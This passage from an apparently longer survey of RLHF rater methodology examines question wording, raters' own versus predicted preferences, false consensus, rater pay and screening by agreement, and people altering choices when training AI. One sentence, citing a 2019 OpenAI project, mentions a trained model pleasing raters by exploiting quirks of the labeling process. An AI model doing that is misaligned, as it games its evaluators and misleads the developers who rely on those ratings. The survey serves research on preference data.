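Developers can also try to change how people make comparisons. Every RLHF algorithm assumes some formula for how people choose, and researchers usually look for a formula that fits people better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead tried to get people to follow the formula.

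Their participants compared short paths of a delivery vehicle on a grid, after learning how the game awards points. Suppose each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50, and the goal is ten moves away. Path A goes three moves away from the goal and picks up two coins, for a score of −1 so far. Path B goes three moves toward the goal and picks up no coins, for a score of −3. If there are no other coins and the vehicle then heads straight for the goal, A finishes with 36 points and B with 40. Partial return, which counts the points earned so far, ranks A higher, while regret, which measures how far the moves fall short of the best possible play, ranks B higher.

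Three groups of nine people each saw a different question. The neutral version was "Which path do you prefer?" "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to favor partial return, and "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to favor regret. Both leading questions moved choices in the intended direction, but the effects were small, and only the one for immediate outcomes was statistically significant.

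The team then repeated the experiment with ten people per group and tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place. They asked one group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping that people would consider both the points so far and the vehicle's final position. Answers did not shift significantly toward that formula, but they did shift significantly toward regret, which the question was not designed to encourage. Researchers can misjudge how participants will interpret a question even when they word it carefully.

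Training had a stronger effect than wording. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught groups of ten to calculate one of the formulas and had them practice applying it, choices in the same game moved clearly toward that formula. When people learned a formula in one game and then made comparisons in another, the training carried over only for partial return, the simpler formula. The researchers suspect that calculating regret had worn the participants out.

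These results don't transfer easily to chatbots. The games involve sequences of decisions, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that the differences between the formulas mostly disappear when a model is trained on single responses. The participants also knew how many points each event was worth, so personal taste played little part. Most importantly, the wordings changed only the criterion for choosing, and no participant had to say which path other people would prefer.

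The same paper cites earlier work by Treiman and colleagues that bears more directly on whose view raters report. People often changed their answers when they believed the answers would shape a learning system. Sometimes they overrode their own judgment and gave a more public-interest answer, to instill norms they thought the system should have. A developer who mentions in the introduction that the ratings will train a chatbot may therefore get different answers to the same question.

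In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) used 720 pairs of real chatbot responses from the dataset that Bai and colleagues had collected at Anthropic. Half the pairs were about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. The 33 raters came from a graduate computer science course. At one time they scored individual responses from 1 to 5, and at another they chose between the two responses in a pair or answered "none". The researchers asked about "quality" in the instructions and deliberately left the word undefined.

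In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, two raters agreed on 59% of response pairs when they chose directly, and on 54% when the researchers inferred their preferences from separate scores. A rater's direct choice matched the preference implied by the same rater's scores only 60% of the time, so raters agreed with themselves across formats hardly more often than they agreed with someone else within a format. The pairs that caused the most disagreement also differed between the two formats, overlapping by about 25%.

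Dsouza and Kovatchev consider it possible that the two formats measure different things. But people also change their minds when the format stays the same, as the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* showed. Dsouza and Kovatchev didn't have raters repeat either format, so their 60% combines any effect of the format with ordinary inconsistency. Both formats also asked about quality without defining it, so the study can't show how many raters were thinking of themselves, other users or the examples from their training session.

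### What raters may hear in "which is better?"

None of these studies compared "which do you prefer?" with "which would most people prefer?" using separate groups of raters and the same chatbot responses, so any estimate of how much the answers would differ has to come from other tasks. A direct test would randomly assign raters to one of the two wordings, specify whose preferences the second group should predict, and compare which response wins each pair. Comparing only how much raters agree would not be enough, because raters who share a misconception can make similar predictions that are wrong. For an 80% chance of detecting a change from 50% to 60% in support for one response, at the 5% significance level, the test would need about 390 raters per wording for a single pair. The grid experiments, with nine or ten people per group, could detect an average shift over many comparisons but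 not a change in the winner of a particular one.

The best current guess is that raters asked "which is better?" mostly give their own views, though an unknown share of answers do not reflect them. The main evidence is Röttger and colleagues' short-definition group, whose pattern of disagreement resembled that of people explicitly asked for their own view. That result concerned hateful posts and one-off work on Mechanical Turk. Raters who have already worked under a company's guidelines, or who know that they are training a product, could give their own views much less often.

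Replacing "better" with a more specific word would probably not be enough, since the short-definition group disagreed as much as the own-view group. A developer who wants rule answers needs to supply detailed guidelines, and one who wants own answers should ask for them and tell raters to disregard what others would think, as Röttger and colleagues did.

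## Asking each rater for both answers

A developer can ask each rater for both her own answer to an item and the answer she expects other people to give, instead of putting the two questions to different groups. The second question adds little work, since she has already read the responses. Having both answers also shows which raters think other people disagree with them, which a comparison between groups cannot show.

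In *SP-Rank* (2026), a recent dataset, 1,152 participants ranked or selected options in questions about geography, movies and paintings, and predicted how others would vote on the same questions. Two other projects are closer to rating chatbots. One paired people's own answers about offensive comments with their predictions of others' answers. The other, by OpenAI, paired two rankings of chatbot responses, but neither was a prediction.

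### Gap, accuracy and correlation

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B, and 60 of them prefer A. Each rater also estimates what percentage of adults in the country would prefer A. The raters who prefer A estimate 55% on average, and those who prefer B estimate 35%. The average estimate is therefore 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 35 = 47%.

The gap is the average prediction minus the raters' own support for A, or 47 − 60 = −13 points. It shows that raters did not treat the two questions as the same, though they may not have made a mistake, because their views may differ from the public's. A gap of zero is harder to interpret. Raters may think they are typical, they may have repeated their first answer without much thought, or differences in opposite directions may have cancelled out, so it helps to count how many raters predicted a majority for the response they did not choose.

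Accuracy is how closely the predictions match the reference group's own answers. If 45% of the country's adults prefer A, the average prediction of 47% is only 2 points too high, and most of the gap reflects a real difference between raters and the public. If the developer had instead asked about the other raters in the study, the same prediction would be 13 points too low. Calculating accuracy requires asking at least a sample of the reference group for their own answers.

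The correlation between own and predicted answers measures false consensus. In the example, people who prefer A give estimates 20 points higher than people who prefer B. As Dawes argued, some correlation is reasonable, so it doesn't prove that raters confused the two questions. A low correlation doesn't prove that the predictions are good either, since all the raters could share the same misconception. Developers should calculate the correlation separately for each item. If they pool many items, clearly good responses will get high marks on both questions and clearly bad ones low marks, which produces a strong correlation even among raters who distinguish the two questions.

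A developer can't tell from any of these three numbers which question a rater was answering when asked only which response was better. To find out, the developer could collect ordinary labels first, ask for both answers a few days later, and look at the cases where a rater's own choice differs from the one she expects most raters to make. If her ordinary label usually matches her own choice in those cases, she was probably reporting her own view.

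The order of the two questions also matters. A rater who has just chosen A may predict a majority for A to seem consistent, or because the arguments for A are fresh in her mind. In 1985, Brian Mullen and colleagues pooled 115 tests of the false consensus effect and found that its size depended partly on whether people gave their choice or their estimate first. The simplest precaution is to randomize the order. The developer can then compare only the first answers to test the effect of wording without influence from an earlier question, and use the second answers to see how much the first question influenced them.

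### Predicting what offends other voters

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Dutta and colleagues (2023) asked American Democrats, Republicans and independents how offensive they found comments on political news, and how offensive they thought each of the other two groups would find them. This produced three sets of raters' own answers and six sets of predictions.

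The 2,310 comments came from the YouTube channels of CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. Of these, 1,110 were about politics in general, 600 contained the word "abortion" and 600 contained the word "gun". To mix easy and hard cases, the researchers sampled comments flagged by nearly all, about half, or almost none of nine automatic classifiers.

Twenty Mechanical Turk workers rated each comment for 10 cents apiece. Two-thirds of the workers in a pilot were Democrats, so the researchers then required at least six raters from each political group for every comment. The main study had 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 independents.

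Weerasooriya and colleagues measured accuracy by reducing each group's answers to a majority verdict and comparing the verdicts using Cohen's kappa. This is like Fleiss' kappa but for two sources of labels, and 0 again means chance agreement. The table shows how closely each group's predictions matched the target group's own verdicts and, for comparison, how closely the predicting group's own verdicts did.

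| Who predicted whom | General comments: predictions | General comments: own verdicts | Abortion comments: predictions | Abortion comments: own verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.38 | 0.34 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.37 | 0.34 | −0.01 | 0.05 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.36 |
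| Republicans predicting independents | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| Democrats predicting independents | 0.43 | 0.43 | −0.04 | 0.03 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues conclude that Republicans were the worst predictors and the least understood group. On general comments, Republicans predicted Democrats less well than independents did, and predicted independents less well than Democrats did. Neither Democrats nor independents predicted Republicans well. In one example, a comment called for Trump and everyone associated with the insurrection to be in prison. Republicans found it offensive and expected independents to find it offensive too, but independents did not.

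The results are more discouraging when the predictions are compared with the predictors' own verdicts. On general comments, people's predictions of another group's reactions matched that group about as well as their own reactions did. The differences are at most 0.04 in either direction, which could easily be chance. On abortion comments, the predictions did worse than the predictors' own verdicts in all six rows. Independents and Republicans largely agreed on which abortion comments were offensive, but each group predicted the other's reactions as if they disagreed.

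One explanation is that people exaggerate how much other political groups differ from them. That would be the opposite of false consensus, in which people assume too much similarity. Both effects could occur, since the classic false consensus studies asked students about their peers and this study named a rival group. Another explanation is that raters took less care over the predictions. The median worker spent 23 minutes on 30 comments, or 46 seconds per comment, and had to give several answers in that time.

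Raters can agree on a prediction and still be wrong. In the general comments, Democrats and independents agreed more closely about what would offend Republicans (0.49) than any two groups did about anything else, yet their predictions matched the Republicans' own judgments at only 0.37 and 0.35. On abortion, Republicans and independents agreed at 0.57 about what would offend Democrats, but neither group predicted better than chance. A developer who relied on agreement between raters to judge predictions would have trusted some of the worst ones.

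The results for gun comments are hard to interpret. All the kappa values are between −0.05 and 0.10, including those for agreement between the groups' own verdicts. Polarization alone would not explain this, because independents should then have agreed with one of the other groups. Perhaps nearly all the comments got the same verdict, which can push kappa toward zero even when raters mostly agree, or perhaps many raters were careless.

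Small panels also limit how high any of these figures could go. If 60% of Republicans would find a comment offensive, a majority of a random panel of seven Republicans will find it offensive only 71% of the time, and two such panels will reach the same verdict only 59% of the time. So even a perfect prediction of Republican opinion would often fail to match the verdict of the six or seven Republicans who rated the comment.

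*Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study, reanalyzed the data using individual ratings, which helps to separate bad predictions from disagreement within the target group. It measured agreement within groups with Krippendorff's alpha, another statistic that corrects for chance, and agreement between groups with a related measure. Republicans agreed with each other about their own reactions at only 0.139, so they were too divided for anyone to have predicted individual Republicans well. Independents' predictions agreed with Republicans' reactions at 0.163, which means they matched a typical Republican slightly better than other Republicans did. Democrats' predictions did worse, at 0.127.

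Pandita and colleagues also found that Republicans predicted independents better than Democrats did, whereas the earlier study found the reverse on general comments. The results probably differ because the follow-up included the abortion comments, on which Republicans and independents had similar views. Both studies found that independents predicted Democrats better than Republicans did. Any broader claim about which group understands the others best depends on the topics researchers choose.

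The follow-up offers weak evidence that raters can agree more when predicting other people's answers than when giving their own. Republicans agreed with each other slightly more about what would offend Democrats (0.164) than about what offended them personally (0.139). This was not true of every group. Democrats, for example, agreed less about what would offend independents (0.143) than about their own reactions (0.176).

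Pandita and colleagues suggest using such data to decide whom to recruit. If one group can reliably predict another's answers, a developer can recruit fewer people from the second group. Otherwise, the developer has to recruit from every group. On this evidence, a developer who wants to know what offends Republicans should ask a large number of Republicans.

Raters in the original study also said whether each comment should be allowed on social media. Of the general comments that their own group found offensive, Democrats and Republicans each wanted to remove 23%, and independents 17%. So even a perfect record of what offended raters would be a poor guide to what they thought platforms should ban.

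Replacing the human predictors with a language model did not work in 2023. Weerasooriya and colleagues told GPT-3.5, now long out of date, to act as a member of one political group and judge how offensive a comment would be to a member of another. Its answers for the six combinations of groups agreed with each other at 0.8 to 0.9, so changing the groups made little difference, and they agreed with the human predictions at only 0.1 to 0.2.

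### Best for me and best for the world

OpenAI published a dataset called CoVal from a study of how the public wants its models to behave. In the study, 1,012 raters from 19 countries each judged responses to between 5 and 20 prompts, mostly on contested subjects. For each prompt, they ranked four responses by their own values and preferences, then ranked the same four by what would be best for the world overall, and gave written reasons for both rankings. The dataset contains 18,384 such assessments.

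In the ranking for the world, raters judge which responses are best for the public rather than predict how others would rank them. CoVal therefore can't show how well raters predict each other, and a developer should not use this second ranking to estimate public opinion.

Some raters may have blurred this distinction anyway. One prompt asked whether people in the world should stop eating beef. Response A listed considerations and left the decision to the individual, B defended personal freedom, C appealed to cultural tradition, and D argued that people should stop. One rater put A first for the world because it was "applicable to most people". Another favored B because it best accommodated the many people in the world with different beliefs. Both reasons concern how well a response would suit other people, which is close to predicting what those people would like.

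The beef prompt also shows how similar the two rankings can be. Of its 14 raters, 8 gave two identical rankings, 4 changed only which responses were tied, and 2 reversed the order of at least one pair. Ranking four responses means ordering six pairs, or 84 pairs across the 14 raters. The raters reversed only 6 of the 84 between their two rankings, and one person made 5 of those reversals.

Neither case is good evidence of a considered difference between personal taste and the public interest. The rater with five reversals flagged D as unacceptable, then ranked it second-best for the world. The other flagged all four responses as unacceptable and explained that "we all deserve good things". A single prompt can't support conclusions about the whole dataset, but these cases show why a developer should read raters' written reasons before treating a difference between two rankings as meaningful.

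The similarity has at least two possible causes. Raters may have considered the public interest from the start. Many justified their personal rankings by saying that a chatbot should inform people and let them decide, which is already a view about how it should treat everyone. But raters always ranked for the world immediately after ranking for themselves, so their first answer may have pulled the second toward it (anchoring). One rater gave the same written reason for both rankings, word for word, and another changed only a few words.

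A comparison with *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* makes anchoring more plausible. Participants in that study changed 26% to 41% of their choices when they judged the same pairs again after three days. On the beef prompt, raters changed only 14 of their 84 pairwise judgments (17%), counting changes to ties, even though the second question was different from the first. This comparison is only suggestive because the responses in the two studies were not equally easy to tell apart.

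Published work on CoVal has mostly used it for other purposes. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) focus on the criteria that raters wrote for judging responses, and say that their post is not about the rankings. In *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) treat the personal rankings as votes in 319 small elections. They note that some raters rank a response they called unacceptable above one they accepted, as the rater with five reversals did. No published work appears to report how often the two rankings differ across all 18,384 assessments.

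Anyone with the data could calculate this, and could also use the raters' other answers to partly test for anchoring. In 47% of assessments, the rater said that the correct answer to the prompt depended on a person's values or culture, and in 29% that there was a single correct answer. Raters have little reason to rank responses differently for themselves and for the world if they think there is a single correct answer, and more reason if they think it depends on values. If the two rankings were equally similar in both cases, that would suggest that raters were repeating their first ranking.

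OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) also compared people's personal rankings with those of a reasoning model, which ranked the same responses according to the company's Model Spec, a document describing how its models should behave. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time, and the disagreements were concentrated on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. This comparison may overstate how well the Model Spec matches public opinion because, as OpenAI points out, the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec.

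OpenAI said it needed more deliberation before making larger changes because the study was designed to reveal individual preferences and did not necessarily account for wider social effects, such as political persuasion at scale. Raters were at least asked to think about such effects when ranking for the world, but if that ranking mostly repeats the personal one, it adds little information about those effects.

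### Why voters predict elections better than they poll

Elections are the best-known case in which people's predictions do better than their own answers, although the evidence so far makes predictions look like a poor substitute. Pollsters usually ask people whom they intend to vote for, which is their own answer, but can also ask them to predict who will win.

The economists David Rothschild and Justin Wolfers compared the two questions in *Forecasting Elections* (2011), using surveys from US presidential elections between 1952 and 2008. In 77 state-level races, the answers to the two questions pointed to different winners. The expectation question was right in 60 of them and the intention question in 17. They estimate that people answered the expectation question as if they had each polled about twenty friends.

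A simple model shows why this helps. As before, own answers from a random sample of n people have a typical error of about 50/√n percentage points. If each person instead reports the average view of twenty randomly chosen members of the public, and these groups do not overlap, n predictions contain as much information as 20n own answers. But predictors may also share a bias of b points, which does not shrink as their number grows. The typical errors are then:

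Own answers: 50/√n

Predictions: √(b² + 50²/(20n))

Setting the two equal gives the largest shared bias at which predictions are still as good as own answers.

| Raters per item | Typical error of own answers | Typical error of unbiased predictions | Shared bias at which predictions lose their advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.8 points | 3.5 points | 15.4 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 1.1 points | 4.9 points |
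| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 0.4 points | 1.5 points |

With ten raters, predictions can be quite biased and still be more accurate than the raters' own answers. With a thousand, a bias of 2 points is enough to make them less accurate. The model overstates the accuracy of predictions because real friends resemble each other and often know the same people, so twenty friends provide less information than twenty strangers.

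Ross and colleagues' student studies give an idea of how large the shared bias can be. Averaging predictions from people on both sides cancels much of the false consensus effect and leaves the shared bias. On average, the students estimated that about 51% of their peers would wear the sandwich board, but 60% agreed to. They estimated that 39% would contest the speeding ticket, but 54% said they would. According to the model, raters' own answers would become more accurate than their predictions with about 26 raters for a question like the first, or 11 for a question like the second.

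Predictions can also compensate for a skewed sample. Suppose a comment offends 30% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 70% of Republicans, and the public contains equal numbers of each, so half the public is offended. In a pool like the one in Weerasooriya and colleagues' pilot, with 66% Democrats, 11% independents and 23% Republicans, only 41% of raters would be offended. Hiring more raters from the same pool would not fix this 9-point error, but accurate predictions from Democrats who knew what Republicans thought could.

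Rothschild and Wolfers found that voters' expectations about who will win could yield accurate forecasts even from extremely skewed samples, such as the supporters of a single party. People's expectations lean toward their preferred candidate by a fairly regular amount, so a forecaster can estimate the lean from past elections and subtract it. A chatbot developer could make the same correction only after collecting, on a set of similar items, both raters' predictions of others' answers and the answers a representative sample of people give for themselves.

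Voters know more than raters do about what other people prefer. They see polls, hear neighbors argue and know how their state voted last time. Nobody publishes polls on which of two chatbot responses people prefer, and most raters never learn whether their guesses were right. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked raters to predict how other political groups would react to particular comments, which is closer to what a chatbot developer would ask. These predictions were no more accurate than the raters' own reactions would have been. When the pool of raters is skewed, setting quotas for each group, as those researchers did, or giving more weight to raters from underrepresented groups is therefore safer than relying on predictions.

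### When friends hide what they think

The twenty friends are useful only if a person knows what they really think. Under pluralistic ignorance, people's public behavior misrepresents their private views, and their acquaintances take it at face value. A member of a fraternity Katz surveyed could have watched twenty friends vote to exclude minorities and concluded that nearly all of them privately objected to admitting minorities. Knowing more people would have made him more confident in the wrong answer. In the model, this is a large shared bias, and neither more friends nor more raters would reduce it.

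This is most likely on subjects where people face disapproval for speaking honestly, such as jokes about religion or complaints about immigration, and less likely on questions such as whether a recipe is easy to follow. Predictions are therefore least trustworthy on the questions where raters also have the strongest reasons to hide their own views.

Weerasooriya and colleagues' data can't show how common pluralistic ignorance is, because no rater predicted the reactions of their own political group. To measure it, researchers would have to ask Republicans to predict how other Republicans would react, or ask a sample of all adults to predict how adults in general would.

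If the raters are a random sample of the reference group, their paired answers are well suited to testing whether they predict the group's opinion correctly. The average own answer is then a fair estimate of what the group thinks, so if the average prediction differs from it by much more than the sampling error, the predictions are wrong. For example, suppose that 60% of 300 randomly chosen adults prefer A, but they estimate on average that 47% of adults do. The gap of 13 points is more than four times the typical sampling error of about 3 points. The main threat to this test is that raters may hide their views from the researcher as well as from their friends, which would distort their own answers and could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is.

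## How pay and quality checks push raters toward the expected majority

A developer can tell raters to give their own answers but reward them for predicting someone else's. This happens when the developer pays a bonus for agreement, hires only people who agree with the staff, or checks labels against an answer key. A rater who wants the money or the job then has a reason to work out what someone else would answer, even if the developer has told her not to.

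### A dollar for matching a peer

The simplest rule of this kind is output agreement, which pays a rater for giving the same answer as another rater. Suppose a rater prefers response A, believes that 70% of her peers will choose B, and earns $1 if her answer matches a randomly chosen peer's. She expects to earn $0.30 on average by choosing A and $0.70 by choosing B. More generally, if she thinks a share q of her peers will choose B, switching from A to B raises her expected pay by q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 dollars, which is positive whenever she believes she is in the minority.

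Comparing her with a group increases the pressure, because a group's majority answer is easier to predict than one person's. If she must match the majority of five peers, she earns about $0.16 for choosing A and about $0.84 for choosing B.

Her peers have the same incentive. If she realizes this, she should expect more than 70% of them to choose B, including some who prefer A. In the first section's example, sixty of the hundred raters prefer A, but all of them believe that most people prefer B. If everyone chooses B, everyone earns the full bonus every time, and anyone who switches to A loses it. The payments would seem to confirm their mistaken belief. Raters could earn just as much by all following a rule unrelated to quality, such as always choosing the longer response.

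False consensus weakens the effect, because people who overestimate how common their view is see less reason to abandon it. In Ross and colleagues' speeding-ticket study, students who would contest the ticket estimated that 51.7% of their peers would pay it. With a $1 bonus for matching a peer's answer, a student with that estimate would gain only about 3 cents on average by switching. Output agreement is most damaging when raters know, or wrongly believe, that their view is unusual. It does not protect minority answers, though some other payment rules, including the Bayesian truth serum, try to.

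### Screening and answer keys

Screening can put far more money at stake than a bonus. Suppose a job pays $1,000 in total, and applicants qualify by matching the majority on at least 15 of 20 test comparisons. An applicant with unusual views would match on 65% of comparisons if she gave her own answers, and on 85% if she gave the answers she expected from others. She would have about a 25% chance of passing with her own answers and about a 93% chance with her predictions, so predicting would raise her expected earnings from $245 to $933.

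Screening changes the data even if every applicant is honest. Suppose 60% of applicants hold common views and match the test's answer key on 85% of comparisons, while the other 40% match it on 65%. After the test, the second group makes up only about 15% of those who pass. On a question where the two groups always take opposite sides, the chance that two raters agree rises from 52% to about 75%. Someone judging the dataset might mistake this higher agreement for more careful rating.

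When raters are checked against an answer key written by the employer, they have to predict the employer's answers instead of their peers'. The vegetarian rater from the first section would pick B, the response defending meat-eating, to match her peers, but D, the one that follows the company's guidelines, to match the key. Employers often mix items from the key in with ordinary work. If the rater can't tell which items are being checked, she has a reason to answer all of them as the employer would, so a key covering one item in ten can also affect her answers to the other nine.

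Test items do much less harm when raters are asked to apply the project's rules, or when one response contains a clear error and a careful rater's own answer will usually match the answer key.

### Agreement rules in published projects

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI selected InstructGPT's raters. The researchers labeled texts for sensitive content, ranked model responses, and measured how often applicants agreed with them on each task. They also scored applicants' own replies to sensitive prompts on a 1–7 scale and asked which topics or cultural groups applicants felt comfortable judging.

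Coyne writes that OpenAI "soft" rejected applicants who agreed with the designers less than 75% of the time. The original source describes a slightly looser process, with "soft cutoffs" of 75% agreement on both flagging and comparisons and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. The researchers then made the final choice subjectively, so an applicant could presumably fall below 75% and still get the job.

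This screening fits the extension role, but the resulting labels are poor evidence of what a wider public prefers, because applicants who ranked responses differently from the researchers were less likely to be hired. Applicants who guessed how the test worked also had a reason to imitate the researchers.

All 19 raters who responded to an anonymous survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. That counts somewhat against Coyne's suspicion that raters didn't know whose standard to apply. But OpenAI had chosen these raters partly for agreeing with its researchers, and a rater can find a task clear without noticing that "harmless" has several possible meanings.

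For an earlier OpenAI project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), researchers gave the labeling company Scale AI written instructions and about 100 comparisons they had made themselves. Many pairs of similar outputs had no clearly correct answer, so agreement was low and quality control was harder. The researchers also warned against relying on the same raters to evaluate the finished model, because a good result shows that the model has learned to please those raters, possibly by exploiting quirks of the labeling process. The same concern applies to raters who predict the majority, because they would approve of a model trained on their predictions.

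*A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes a general procedure for selecting raters by agreement. Researchers label a small amount of data, measure how closely each rater agrees with them, and pick a high-agreement group as "super raters". Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, however, did not filter raters by agreement. According to Coyne, they chose people mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that diverse data would be as useful as a smaller, more strictly checked dataset.

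A numerical cutoff like OpenAI's is hard to find in documents from 2025 and 2026. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values and collect data, quotes Anthropic's description of its data work for Claude 3. In that passage, Anthropic lists tasks such as choosing preferred outputs and says that outside platforms hire and manage the workers, but gives no agreement threshold. Anthropic made a similar statement about Claude 4. A platform may still screen workers by agreement, so someone judging a dataset should ask the platform as well as the developer.

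*PrivacyAlign* (2026), a dataset about whether AI agents reveal private information, is one of the closest recent examples. Raters compared two possible agent actions, marked leaks and omissions, and chose the action they preferred. The researchers collected at least two sets of labels for each training item and three for each test item, and asked for more when there was no clear majority. This rule doesn't penalize disagreement, but it can make opinion look more united than it is, as the small panels behind the ETHICS dataset can. If people are split 60 to 40 on an item, two raters will still agree 52% of the time.

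*PrivacyAlign* also included checks that don't depend on other raters' opinions. The interface warned raters about contradictions and required explanations of a minimum length. Raters recorded their judgment before seeing an AI-written summary of the differences between the two actions, and could then correct anything they had overlooked. The researchers manually reviewed raters with a high rate of flags and deleted all work from those they confirmed were doing poor work. Whether this protects unusual views depends on what raises a flag. Flagging contradictions is reasonable, but flagging frequent disagreement with the majority would again give raters an incentive to predict the majority's answer.

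Even quality checks that ignore agreement between raters can change the results. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, average ratings moved by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale, and majority verdicts changed, as described earlier. Developers should therefore keep the removed labels and report results with and without them.

### Guessing what the client wants

Field studies give some evidence that data workers try to infer what clients want. For *Between Subjectivity and Imposition* (2020), Miceli, Schuessler and Yang observed work at image-labeling companies in Buenos Aires and Sofia and conducted 24 interviews with workers, managers and engineers.

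In one project, the Buenos Aires company was trying to win a contract from a large local corporation. The client wanted it to count and classify vehicles in video from a gas station, but left the categories to the workers. They began with cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans, then had to decide whether an SUV was a car and whether ambulances needed their own category. Several said they worried that they didn't know exactly what the client expected. One reviewer said they were "not really used to this kind of ambiguity". The workers had unusual freedom to use their own judgment, but the company had to please the client to win the contract.

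The Sofia company usually received detailed instructions. In a project on photographs of damaged cars, workers outlined each damaged area and classified the type and severity of the damage. If their labels were inconsistent, a colleague called them into the office to work on the task together. The company's founder considered these "alignment meetings" important for getting everyone to understand the images in the same way. That is reasonable when the client has defined the categories and wants workers to apply them. A similar meeting about which chatbot response people personally prefer would teach them to report a shared answer.

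*The Data-Production Dispositif* (2022) extends this research to three online work platforms in Venezuela and a company in Argentina, using 55 interviews and 210 instruction documents. In the documents, the researchers found clients prompting workers "to think in terms of what the requester wants", threatening to ban them or withhold payment, and defining accuracy arbitrarily. In one task, much like rating chatbots, workers had to choose the better of two lists of search suggestions.

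The two studies make it plausible that experienced workers treat an apparently open question as a test of what the client wants, but they don't show how often this happens. Most of the work involved images or fixed categories, and neither study compared workers' private preferences with the labels they submitted. Raters recruited for a single academic survey also have less reason to worry about a client.

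### Choices that will train an AI

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues noted that people may also change their answers to influence an AI that learns from them. In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) ran two experiments with the ultimatum game to test whether people would do so even if it cost them money. In the game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the split is rejected, neither player gets anything.

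Participants played 24 rounds as the responder, half with a human proposer and half with an AI, and received offers of $1 to $6. The researchers classed offers below $4 as unfair. They told a randomly chosen group that its choices would train an AI its members would face in a later session, and repeated this every round next to a picture of a webcam. They did not mention training to the control group.

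In the first experiment, the 110 people in the training group accepted fewer unfair offers than the 103 in the control group. The published test statistic implies a fairly small difference of about 0.36 standard deviations. Acceptance of fair offers did not differ significantly.

The training group could have been trying to get better offers for itself later, so the second experiment added a group who knew that only others would face the AI they trained. This new group also accepted fewer unfair offers than the control group, by about 0.69 standard deviations. The drop was 0.62 for people training an AI they would face themselves, and the difference between the two training groups was not statistically significant. Both also accepted somewhat fewer fair offers than the control group, mainly because they rejected more offers of $4.

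Participants lost little money by rejecting an offer. They received 5% of their winnings from one randomly chosen round, so turning down $3 had a 1 in 24 chance of costing them 15 cents, an average loss of about 0.6 cents. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently if more money were at stake.

The change also persisted when people were no longer training an AI. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024) reports five experiments by the same researchers. They invited participants back to play again and told them that this time their choices would not train an AI. Participants who had previously trained an AI still behaved differently, which the researchers interpret as a habit. If this also happens when people train chatbots, a rater could carry habits from a training project into a later survey of personal preferences.

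These results fit better with people trying to teach a norm than with people predicting others. Nobody asked participants what most people would do or paid them for matching anyone, and they gave up money even when only strangers would deal with the AI. In the terms used for raters, their choices look more like public-interest answers than predicted ones.

But participants may have had motives other than a deliberate wish to teach the AI. The team did not ask about their motives, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU. Kool suggested that participants may simply have followed a natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without thinking much about the consequences. In the 2023 experiments, the webcam picture might also have made people feel watched.

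Later experiments in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) support Kool's suggestion. This time the AI would learn to respond to proposals that the participants or other people made in a later session. A participant who planned to make low offers to the AI could accept unfair offers now, both to earn money and to teach the AI to accept them. Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman, Ho and Kool conclude that people training an AI rely more on intuition than on calculation. That makes a selfish strategy unlikely, but an intuitive rejection could still come from either a wish to teach the AI or simple annoyance.

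Raters' beliefs about the model can also affect their preferences. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can take a short route along a cliff or a longer, safer one. A rater who trusts the car to drive perfectly might prefer the short route, while one who expects mistakes might prefer the long one, even if both want the same thing. In the paper's human study, influencing participants' beliefs about what the agent could do significantly changed their preferences. A rater influenced by such beliefs is predicting the model's abilities rather than other people's answers.

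These studies used games and sequences of actions, so the size of any effect on ratings of chatbot responses is unknown. They show that a person's label can differ from their everyday preference even when agreeing with others doesn't raise their pay.

### When paying for agreement is right

Paying people to match each other works well when the developer wants to know what those people think others consider acceptable. The economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber used it this way in a 2013 paper on social norms. Participants rated each possible action in a described situation on a four-point scale from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate. The researchers picked one action at random and paid a bonus to participants whose rating of it matched the most common rating in their session. A participant who saw nothing wrong with an action but expected most others to rate it inappropriate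 would therefore have the best chance of earning the bonus by also rating it inappropriate.

Krupka and Weber applied the method to two versions of the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has no say. In the standard version, the decider starts with $10 and can give some away. In the other, both people start with $5, and the decider can give money or take it. Participants rated ending up with all $10 as less appropriate when it meant taking the other person's $5 than when it meant giving nothing. Such ratings also helped predict how people divided money in different versions of the game.

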